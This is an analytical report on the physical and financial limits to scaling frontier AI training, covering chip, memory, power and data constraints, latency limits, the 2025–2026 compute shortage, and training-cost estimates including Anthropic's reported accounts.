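A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use almost 20 million H100-equivalents, about as many as manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI expected AI chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year. Its central estimate was that a single developer would have 100 million H100-equivalents for training in 2030, five times what the run would need.

The expected bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and the processor into one unit. Making the processors looked easier. In 2024, Nvidia's H100 chips needed only about 5% of the capacity of one advanced production process at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. If TSMC gave AI all of its most advanced production, the largest possible training run would grow roughly tenfold, but none of that capacity would be left for phones and laptops.

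### Data

Developers count text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A larger model, with more parameters (the values that training adjusts), also needs more tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. If $D$ is the number of tokens, $r$ the number of tokens per parameter and $C$ the compute, then

$$C = \frac{6D^2}{r} \qquad\text{and}\qquad D = \sqrt{\frac{rC}{6}}$$

The Chinchilla rule sets $r$, the ratio of training tokens to parameters, at about 20, so a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed, which is enough for a run of 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

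To fill the gap, developers could use the internet's roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. If each image or second of video is equivalent to 22 tokens of text, they would add about 400 trillion tokens. The figure of 22 is little more than a guess, since plausible values range from 2 to 290. It is also unclear how much training on video would improve a model's reasoning.

*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay from 2025, argues that text will run out sooner than the Chinchilla rule implies. Many recent models are sparse, which means they save compute by using only a fraction of their parameters for each token. But a model that uses 1 in 32 of its parameters learns best from about six times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, so the essay suggests that $r$ could reach 240. By the formula above, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would then need about 2,800 trillion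 tokens. Training on the same text five times is almost as good as having five times as much text, so about 570 trillion different tokens would be enough. That is still more than the whole indexed web contains, including low-quality pages.

Synthetic data could remove this limit, but generating it takes compute. A developer that wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its current best one can generate the training data by having the current model reason step by step. This takes about ten times as much compute per answer, and the answers are about as good as those of a model trained with ten times the compute. Epoch AI estimates that generating a full dataset this way takes about as much compute as training the new model on it. The total compute needed therefore doubles, which sets a developer back by six months if its compute grows fourfold a year.

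This method might not work for all kinds of data. A model that learns mostly from the output of other models can stop improving or get worse, and developers can check a computer program more easily than an essay. But reasoning training already needs little human material. Epoch AI estimated in *AI in 2030* that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used tens of millions of human-made tokens to train its R1 model to reason, and that models generated trillions more from them.

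### Latency and the critical batch size

Extra chips can shorten a training run only up to a point, because some steps have to wait for others. The model processes a batch of data, works out how to adjust its parameters, and adjusts them before it starts the next batch. Within each batch, the data pass through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards. Each layer takes a minimum amount of time, since chips need a moment to start a calculation and to send each other the results. The shortest possible duration is

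$$\text{duration} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{tokens per batch}} \times \text{layers} \times \text{delay per layer}$$

In one example, Epoch AI assumed a delay of 120 microseconds per layer, batches of 60 million tokens and nine months of training. The largest model that could be trained in that time would have 700 trillion parameters and use 14,000 trillion tokens of training data. Training would take 6 × 10³¹ FLOP and about 230 million batches, with a tenth of a second for each batch. The study's full range starts lower, at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, because it allows for longer delays between servers.

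Larger batches would mean fewer steps. But each batch is only a sample, from which the training software estimates how to adjust the parameters. Once the estimate is accurate, a larger sample hardly improves it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, describe this with an approximation from earlier research:

$$\Delta L = \frac{\Delta L_{\text{max}}}{1 + b_{\text{crit}}/b}$$

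Here $\Delta L$ is the improvement from one step, $b$ is the batch size, and $\Delta L_{\text{max}}$ is the improvement from an infinitely large batch. The critical batch size, $b_{\text{crit}}$, is the size beyond which larger batches become less worthwhile.

| Batch size relative to the critical size | Share of the maximum improvement | Share after doubling the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 17% |
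| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 91% | 95% |

Doubling the batch size almost halves the number of training steps when batches are small, but when they are very large it doubles the computation with almost no reduction in steps. The critical batch size, around which this benefit starts to fade, probably rises as models improve, because a good model's remaining errors are subtle and take a larger sample to detect.

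### Projections since 2024

*AI in 2030*, which Epoch AI published a year later, projected that the largest training run of 2030 would use 10²⁹ FLOP and about 10 GW of power. This is half the compute of the earlier projection but considerably more power. The power figure is higher because the forecasters extrapolated the past growth in training runs' power use, about 2.1-fold a year, instead of adding up expected savings.

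Another 2025 forecast, by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, put the largest runs of 2030 at 4 to 16 GW. It rests on a simple relation:

$$\text{growth in power} = \frac{\text{growth in compute}}{\text{growth in efficiency} \times \text{growth in duration}}$$

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency 1.4-fold and duration 1.15-fold, power has to grow 2.8-fold. The forecast's range is 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold.

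The most important change since 2024 is that training runs are expected to lengthen more slowly. Epoch AI and EPRI projected increases of only 10% to 20% a year, compared with 26% to 50% in the past. Their reasons were that many runs already lasted more than 100 days and that a developer that trains for too long can fall behind a rival that starts later with better methods. Developers could compensate with larger clusters, which would raise the power required towards 16 GW, or accept slower growth in compute.

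The forecast made with EPRI covers demand and does not model in detail whether suppliers could meet it. It found that AI data centres in the US could plausibly exceed 50 GW by 2030, well above the 30 GW that the 2024 study expected. If the largest training run could again use about 26% of the total, it would have about 13 GW.

Chips give another way to check these projections. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power while they ran, according to Epoch AI, which expected the installed total to grow 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, if training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and the length of runs 1.15-fold, the largest run of 2030 would use about 35% of the total, more than the 2024 study expected one developer to have available. If the total instead triples every year, as it did in 2025, the share would be about 9%. Whether training compute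 can keep growing this fast therefore depends largely on how fast the industry adds chips.

### Lead times

Even if suppliers can deliver enough by 2030, growing lead times could slow the expansion, as Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025. A thousandfold expansion would be ruinous if the returns disappointed, so investors prefer to expand in steps of perhaps tenfold and to see what each step earns before they pay for the next. Larger steps require slower kinds of construction:

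| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

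Investment rises about 10,000-fold from the top of the table to the bottom, and the lead time grows by four to five years. Edelman and Ho concluded that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and its stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. Allowing for longer lead times, Edelman and Ho expected one in about 2035.

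At growth of 2.2-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. If the first tenfold increase takes one year longer and the next takes two years longer, the trillion-dollar cluster arrives in about 2033. Edelman and Ho also say each tenfold increase might add only four months. In the same passage they expect eight months rather than a year, so the one-year rule is rough.

The best evidence against the argument is Colossus, the data centre that xAI built in 122 days to train its Grok 3 model. It held more than 100,000 H100s, and a project of that size typically takes about two years. Developers can also apply for permits before they have funding, and a government could speed up construction if it considered AI urgent. But Colossus shows only that a determined company can build a data centre quickly. Most of the delay in the table comes from chip factories and power plants, where the precedents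 are slower. TSMC expected its Arizona factory to take about three years to build, not counting permits.

Investors might also commit money without waiting for returns if test results convinced them that the next model would pay off. Edelman and Ho expected the 2.2-fold growth rate of spending on compute to decline, but in autumn 2026 spending at both OpenAI and Anthropic was still growing faster than that. However, they expected the longest delays only at investments of hundreds of billions of dollars.

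*Slowdown After 2028* predicts a slowdown for a different reason, the limit on what anyone can pay. It estimates that the cost of a frontier training system grows 2.35-fold a year and would reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. If funding stayed at its 2028 level, compute would grow only as fast as chips became cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Another 2,000-fold increase, like that of the six years to 2028, would then take 22 years.

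In the discussion below the essay, one commenter replied that chip factories would keep expanding even if investment grew more slowly. He estimated that computing power would grow 1.3-fold a year from higher production and 1.2-fold from better hardware, or 1.56-fold in total. A 2,000-fold increase would then take 17 years. Chip companies might also have to accept lower profits. Cutting all avoidable profit margins could reduce the cost of a training system by about 60%, but this one-time saving would be worth less than three years of growth at the slower rate.

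### Physical limits of chips and networks

Energy efficiency cannot improve forever. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much room is left in CMOS, the technology behind almost all digital chips. A chip uses energy mainly to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them, so the energy for one operation is roughly

$$E = N\left(Q + C_L \, \ell \, V^2\right)$$

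$N$ is the number of transistors that switch during the operation, and each switch also charges one wire. $Q$ is the heat from one transistor switching, $C_L$ is the capacitance of a metre of wire, $\ell$ is the average length of a wire, and $V$ is the voltage.

Physics sets a minimum for $Q$. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit always releases a small amount of heat that depends on the temperature, and a reliable transistor uses perhaps 10 to 100 times that much energy. Wires have more room for improvement. Smaller transistors would shorten the wires, and reducing the voltage from 0.6 to 0.1 volts would cut their energy use 36-fold. But at very low voltages, transistors leak current and make errors.

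Ho and colleagues combined plausible ranges for each quantity and estimated a limit of about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule with 4-bit numbers. They estimated that 16-bit operations take 16 times as much energy, which lowers the limit to 2.9 × 10¹⁴. An H100 achieves about 1.4 × 10¹², so chips could become roughly 200 times as efficient. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times.

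Since 2000, the energy efficiency of chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, chips would achieve a 200-fold gain and reach the limit in 21 years, in about 2044. Epoch AI and EPRI reported a faster gain of 40% a year for leading AI chips. At that rate, chips would reach the limit in about 2039. Even if only a 40-fold gain is possible, the faster pace could continue until about 2034.

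After that, electricity would limit how cheap computing could become. At 2023 prices, the electricity to run an H100 for five years cost about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price. Factories could keep making chips cheaper, but each operation would still need the same amount of energy. This limit applies only to today's kind of chip, since Ho and colleagues left out analog chips, chips that compute inside their memory, and reversible computing, which recovers energy that ordinary chips lose as heat.

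Moving data between chips could limit training much sooner. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with $n$ rows and $n$ columns takes $n^3$ multiplications, but the chip moves only about $3n^2$ numbers to and from its memory, so it does about $n/3$ multiplications for each number it moves. An H100 needs tables of about 900 by 900 to stay busy. When developers divide a training run among more chips, each chip gets smaller tables and spends more time waiting for data.

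Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs on H100s with an ordinary network. In runs larger than about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, each chip ran at less than 80% of the speed it could sustain alone. That threshold is a tenth the size of the run Epoch AI judged feasible for 2030. Larger models can still be trained beyond it, but at a higher cost, because ten times as many chips would do only about five times as much work. Faster links between servers, which Nvidia already sold in 2024, would keep the chips efficient up to about 10³⁰ FLOP.

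Latency is a harder limit, because more chips don't help at all. The largest run that can finish in time is

$$C_{\text{max}} \propto \left(\frac{b}{L} \times \frac{t}{t_L}\right)^2$$

where $b$ is the batch size, $L$ the number of layers, $t$ the duration of the run and $t_L$ the delay for each multiplication. With batches of 4 million tokens, 100 layers, three months and 9 microseconds, the limit is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Because of the square, a batch twice as large would allow a run four times as large, and small errors in the assumptions have large effects. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the result accurate to within one or two orders of magnitude.

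A late-2024 projection had training runs reaching 10²⁸ FLOP in about three years and 10³¹ in about seven, if compute kept growing 4.2-fold a year. Both levels will probably be reached later than that, since Epoch AI has since reported a year with little growth in training compute.

Without a new kind of technology, better hardware could cut the delay about tenfold, which would raise the latency limit by a factor of 100 at most. Better training methods might raise it more. In their main scenario, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. DeepSeek's researchers measured growth closer to the cube root. If they are right, chips could stay efficient up to about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. However, many of their models were smaller than the Chinchilla rule recommends, so the result may not hold for frontier models. Models with fewer but wider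 layers would also help, but there is little research on how much performance they would lose.

A developer would probably run out of money before it reached the latency limit. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than $1 trillion, and one of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP more than $20 trillion.

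## Records of chips, memory and electricity supply in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI projected in 2024 that electricity would run short before chips. The best-documented shortage of 2025 and 2026 was in high-bandwidth memory. Prices rose and some developers limited their customers' usage, but the total supply of computing power still grew quickly.

### Growth in chips and data centres

Nobody counts the world's AI chips directly. Epoch AI publishes estimates in a public database, *AI Chip Sales*, based on company revenues, chip prices, analysts' figures and press reports. It converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Most of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Those for Nvidia are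 the most reliable, because Nvidia discloses the most, and those for Amazon's Trainium are the least.

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between two generations of chips, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

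Some suppliers grew much faster than the average. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the quarter before. The newer chips were more powerful, so the computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. That is about a tenth of what all manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.

Sales figures include chips that are not yet running. To see what operates at individual sites, Epoch AI estimates the power capacity of large data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements, and then works out how many chips that power could run. The largest site's computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling about every seven months.

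| Date | Largest data centre | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| July 2026 (expected) | Colossus 2 (xAI) | 1.1 million |
| October 2027 (expected) | Goodnight (for Google DeepMind) | 2.0 million |
| January 2028 (expected) | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million |

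The trend is based on only ten past records. When Epoch AI varied the dates and sizes at random within their likely errors, the growth rate was usually between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

As of June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when it expected the record for the largest site to return roughly to its trend. Extending that trend to January 2028 gives about 5 million H100-equivalents, somewhat more than Hyperion would have. Training need not slow as much as the growth of the largest site, because developers can link several sites, though they have not yet done this at the largest scale.

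### The compute crunch estimate

Peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how many customers a chip can serve. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Each customer sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back.

The rack first reads the requests, which takes mostly arithmetic. It then writes the answers one token at a time, and for every token it has to move the whole model, about 500 gigabytes, from memory to the processors. It can do this once for many customers together. If it serves $B$ customers at a time, and arithmetic and data movement can overlap, the time for the whole group is roughly

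$$t = \max(1.5B,\; 869 + 0.5B) \text{ milliseconds}$$

The first term is the arithmetic and the second is the data movement. With 100 customers, data movement takes longer, and the rack produces about 109,000 tokens per second. With 869 customers, the two take equally long, and the rack produces about 667,000. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit, and adding customers only makes everyone wait longer. Longer requests need more memory and arithmetic. At 25,000 tokens per request, arithmetic becomes the limit at only 130 customers.

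Real machines are slower than this. After comparing a fuller version of the model with 111 test runs, Epoch AI lowered its estimate for short requests to about 400,000 tokens per second per rack. The GB200 and the similar GB300 made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI multiplied the speed per rack by the number of racks sold and estimated that the two together could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second, depending on the length of the requests. It expected this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year.

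Demand is harder to estimate. The number of tokens Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year, and so has an estimate of the total for all providers. Epoch AI also estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second.

If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity grows 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to capacity grows 2.9-fold each year. The table shows how long demand would take to overtake capacity at these rates.

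| Tokens in each request | Capacity (tokens written per second) | If demand starts at 200 million | If demand starts at 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 51 months | 18 months |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 38 months | 5 months |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10 months | Already short |

The estimate of when a crunch would start ranges from "already" to more than four years away, which is too wide to predict a date. It suggests that a crunch would affect long requests first. These come mostly from AI agents, which are programs that work through many steps on their own, such as ones that write software.

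The growth figures for demand may also be too high for this purpose. They count tokens from small, cheap models together with tokens from large ones, and some of the growth probably came from new uses that better small models made affordable. Capacity has also grown faster than Epoch AI expected in May. In November 2026, it reported that the capacity to serve agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold figure comes from an index that also counts memory and communication between chips (described on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page). If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, tenfold growth in demand would outpace it by a factor of 2.2 a year instead of 2.9.

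Usage limits and rising rental prices are more direct evidence that computing power was scarce in 2026. Anthropic lowered its customers' quotas at busy hours and rewarded them for using its models at other times. Software developers complained about usage limits and about third-party tools being blocked, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reported in March that rental prices were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old.

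### Customers and researchers on the same chips

A developer can use the same chips to serve customers, run experiments or train its next model. In the first half of 2026, about 27% of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure went to serving customers. A developer that started with 100 units of compute and the same split would have 73 units for R&D. If its compute grew fourfold in a year while customers' demand for tokens grew tenfold, and each token took as much compute as before, serving customers would take 270 of its 400 units. That would leave 130 units for R&D, only 1.8 times the original amount. If both growth rates continued for another year, serving customers would take 2,700 units, but the developer would have only 1,600.

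Better hardware eases the competition for compute between serving customers and R&D. Epoch AI's figures for agents imply that a unit of compute served about 1.8 times as many tokens as a year earlier. With that gain, serving customers in the first year takes about 150 units and leaves 250 for R&D, 3.4 times the starting amount.

Anthropic chose to limit customers' usage at busy hours while spending most of its compute budget on R&D, so the shortage affected customers first. This probably cost Anthropic revenue that could have paid for later training. Chiam and colleagues estimated that Anthropic added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February 2026 and would have added more with more compute.

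Researchers' own use of AI agents is another growing source of demand for chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the value of that use at OpenAI was doubling about every month. That growth can't continue for long without taking compute from experiments or customers.

Developers can also take chips from other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only about 20% to 30% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. Other uses included the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Google's and Meta's users, smaller language models, image generators, and models for biology and robotics. The three developers could double their compute by raising their share from 25% to 50%, even if factories made no new chips.

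In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI suspected that the price included a large premium. It also named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes of a rise of about 30% in the hourly price of renting AI chips that year.

### Packaging, memory and processors

Processors, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging each come from a few suppliers, and chip production can grow only as fast as the supply of whichever is scarcest.

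Packaging ran short first. TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, places the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring. In late 2024 and early 2025, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then expanded, and the four companies' share fell to between 80% and 85%. Demand was still strong in October 2026, when TSMC promised its customers enough capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

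Memory became harder to get as packaging became more available. Nvidia's B300 chip carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, twice as much as the older H200. The same four companies used nearly all of the world's supply of this memory in the second half of 2025, even though US export controls had by then shut Chinese buyers out of the market. Epoch AI calculated that memory rose from 52% of the four companies' spending on chip components in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes memory as perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025.

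Memory was still scarce a year later. SK hynix (2026), one of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory, earned an operating profit of 80% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. It expected demand to exceed supply through 2030, and customers had signed contracts for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 output. Including orders still under negotiation, it effectively had no high-bandwidth memory or ordinary DRAM left to sell through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026).

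SK hynix gains if investors believe the shortage will last, and its shares rose 11% on the day of the announcement, so its past results are stronger evidence than its forecast. Its revenue had more than quadrupled in a year. A memory maker can't expand its factories that fast, and SK hynix expected the volume of the whole DRAM market to grow only about 25% in 2027. Much of the increase must have come from higher prices.

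Some customers responded to the shortage by planning to use stacks of eight memory layers instead of twelve, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, a Chinese report on SK hynix's conference call. This spreads the same total memory over more stacks, so they can build more AI chips. Each chip has less memory than originally planned, though denser layers make up for much of the loss. Part of the shortage therefore makes chips somewhat weaker instead of reducing their number.

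More investment will not relieve the shortage quickly. SK hynix planned to spend much more on new capacity in 2027, but its managers said that advanced memory takes more manufacturing steps, so new factories add less output than they once did. The analyst Ben Bajarin explained in Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* that chip companies also fear overbuilding, because they don't want factories standing idle in seven or eight years.

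Processors were easier to get at first. Epoch AI found that the four big chip designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor production in 2025, so they could outbid makers of phones and laptops when they needed more. Outbidding them became harder in 2026, as AI chips moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. By March, Chiam and colleagues were reporting a shortage of 3-nanometre wafers, the silicon discs from which factories cut processors.

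In January, TSMC announced that it would spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026. By October, its budget had risen to between $60 billion and $64 billion. It had nearly 25 construction projects under way, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on its October conference call. One was an additional 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan, due to start mass production in the first half of 2028. That wait of more than a year is consistent with the long lead times for chip factories.

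### Electricity and construction

AI data centres drew tens of gigawatts worldwide in 2026, comparable to New York state's demand, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. Chips become 40% more efficient each year, so if the computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold in a year, the electricity needed to run them grows only about 1.8-fold.

The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in the spring of 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year, which suggests that a shortage of electricity was not leaving its chips in warehouses. This is only one company, and it may have been better at securing power than others. SK hynix's finance chief said that the electricity capacity secured by large cloud companies had more than doubled in a year, which would be faster than the 1.8-fold growth that their chips require. He had an interest in reporting strong growth,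 and power under contract may not yet be connected.

Construction times differ widely from site to site. Epoch AI recorded no running chips at xAI's Colossus 2 in February 2025 and 280,000 H100-equivalents in October. It expected 1.1 million by July 2026, about 16 months after the first entry. Meta's Hyperion had no running chips in December 2024, and Epoch AI expected the site's first large block of capacity in January 2028, three years later.

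Sites that opened in 2026 mostly secured their power, transformers and generators earlier, when there was less competition for them. Delays in 2026 in ordering this equipment or connecting to the grid would therefore affect openings in 2027 and later. The expected pause in record-sized data centres until late 2027 could be an early sign of such delays or could reflect when a few companies decided to build, and completion dates alone aren't enough to determine which.

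### Effects on frontier training

The leading developers kept adding compute throughout the shortage. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than it spent in the whole first half of the year. Higher prices explain only part of its growth in spending. Even if Anthropic paid 30% more for every chip-hour than a year earlier, a fourfold rise in spending would buy about three times as much compute.

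A 30% price rise slows training somewhat, because a developer with a fixed budget can buy 23% less compute. If its compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year, the developer makes up this loss in a little over two months.

It is less clear whether training runs kept growing. The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. But in 2026 the largest known run was still that of xAI's Grok 4, which was released in July 2025 and trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers now rarely disclose the size of their runs, so there may have been larger ones.

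A chip shortage is unlikely to explain any such pause. Colossus 2 was expected to have 1.1 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. At 25% utilisation, that many could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, nearly five times the compute needed to train Grok 4. If nobody used a site like this for a single huge run, developers probably preferred to use their compute for experiments, post-training and serving customers.

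China offers a rough comparison, because export controls have restricted its supply far more than the memory shortage has restricted anyone else's. About 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China. Yet in October 2026, GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, performed as well on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. This suggests a developer can follow the leaders closely with much less compute. It is weaker evidence of how fast the leaders could advance if their supply were cut, because followers can distill the leaders' models.

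Supply records can't show how much more developers would have bought. When a factory sells everything it makes, its sales equal its capacity, whether buyers wanted 10% more or ten times more. Subtracting known buyers' use from total supply doesn't measure this unmet demand either. Epoch AI warns that the remainder is only a rough indication of unused capacity, and for memory it includes purchases by other buyers, such as the Chinese companies that stockpiled in late 2024.

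The memory shortage is probably smaller than orders suggest. SK hynix's customers wanted more than twice as much as it could supply, but buyers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask for too much, although the deposits in SK hynix's long-term contracts discourage this. If the orders were genuine and memory were the only limit, meeting them in full would roughly double the output of AI chips. At growth of 2.5-fold a year, output doubles in about nine months anyway. The shortage has therefore probably delayed the supply of new chips by less than nine months, and the leading developers by less than that, since they could outbid other buyers.

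Leading AI companies will gain less from outbidding others as their share of the world's chips grows. If memory is still scarce then, they will have to choose between turning away customers and slowing their research.

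## Company accounts and the cost of training frontier models

The chip shortage of 2026 raised the rental price of AI chips by about 30%, but developers' own expansion raised their costs far more. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure, for example, grew almost fivefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Such growth can continue only while customers or investors pay for it, and company accounts show how much each contributed.

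### How to cost a training run

The simplest method multiplies chip-hours by the hourly price of renting a chip. Epoch AI did this for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. It estimated that OpenAI had used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. These ranges give a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, and values in the middle of each range give about $390 million.

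Rental prices include the cloud company's profit, so they overstate the cost for a developer that owns its chips. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, therefore preferred to amortise the hardware. The developer still has the chips when the run is over, so this method counts only the value they lose in the meantime:

$$\text{hardware cost} \approx P \times 10^{-0.14a} \times 0.32\,t$$

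$P$ is the purchase price of the chips, servers and network, $a$ is how many years the chips had been available when the run began, and $t$ is the length of the run in years. The numbers 0.14 and 0.32 come from the same assumption, that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips appear.

Cottier and colleagues put the purchase price of GPT-4's hardware at $800 million. If the chips were two years old and the run took three months, the formula gives $800 million × 0.52 × 0.32 × 0.25, or about $33 million. Their own estimate, which includes electricity, was $40 million.

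Both figures are correct, because the run used up $40 million and somebody had to raise $800 million before it could start. A developer that rents its chips avoids raising the larger sum, but its cloud provider then has to find the money. If investors and lenders pull back, the larger sum is harder to replace.

Staff are the other big expense. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, including experiments. Hardware made up 47% to 64% of the cost, staff 29% to 49%, and energy only 2% to 6%. The staff figures are rough because they rest on lists of contributors and on websites that collect salary data. They also include pay in shares, without which staff made up 19% to 33%.

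With energy at 6% or less, even a doubling of electricity prices would have added little to the cost of these models.

The cost of experiments is the hardest part to estimate. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the total compute used to develop a model was between 1.2 and 4 times the compute used for its final training run. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and only about $500 million on final runs, which suggests a much higher multiple. The two ratios are not quite comparable, because the $5 billion also paid for basic research and for models that OpenAI never released.

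The $5 billion figure for R&D compute is uncertain. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and a further sum on research. It charged $1 billion of the research cost to that year and spread the rest over later years. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI spread the research cost over two years, which puts research at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion. If OpenAI spread it over three years, the total was $6 billion.

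### Growth in training costs

Cottier and colleagues applied their method to 41 models from late 2015 to 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The amortised cost of the final run grew 2.4-fold a year (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). Costs based on rental prices were about twice as high but grew at almost the same rate, 2.5-fold a year. Leaving out models trained on Google's TPUs, whose cost outsiders have to guess, raised the growth rate to about threefold a year.

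If costs grow 2.4-fold a year, a frontier training run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. GPT-4.5 was close to this trend. Applying that growth rate to GPT-4's $40 million gives about $220 million for early 2025, or $440 million at rental prices, compared with the $390 million calculated above for GPT-4.5. xAI's Grok 4 was well above the trend, as its 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost about $1.1 billion in mid-2025 at $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation.

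OpenAI then used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, yet Epoch AI reported that the company's spending on R&D compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The cost of a single run is no longer a good guide to the cost of staying at the frontier, and a company's total compute bill is a better one.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, contains the most detailed accounts of any frontier developer. US rules require audited annual figures in a prospectus. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the figures for 2026 are unaudited.

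| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating loss | Compute cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $433 million | – | $10.60 |
| 2024 | $386 million | About $2.4 billion | $2.98 billion | About $6 |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $7.33 billion | $8.06 billion | $1.60 |
| January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $18.8 billion | $1.26 billion | $0.57 |

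The revenues and losses up to 2025 come from Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, the compute bill for 2025 from Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*, and the figures for 2026 from CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. The compute figure for 2024 is a third of the 2025 figure, based on the threefold rise Business Standard describes.

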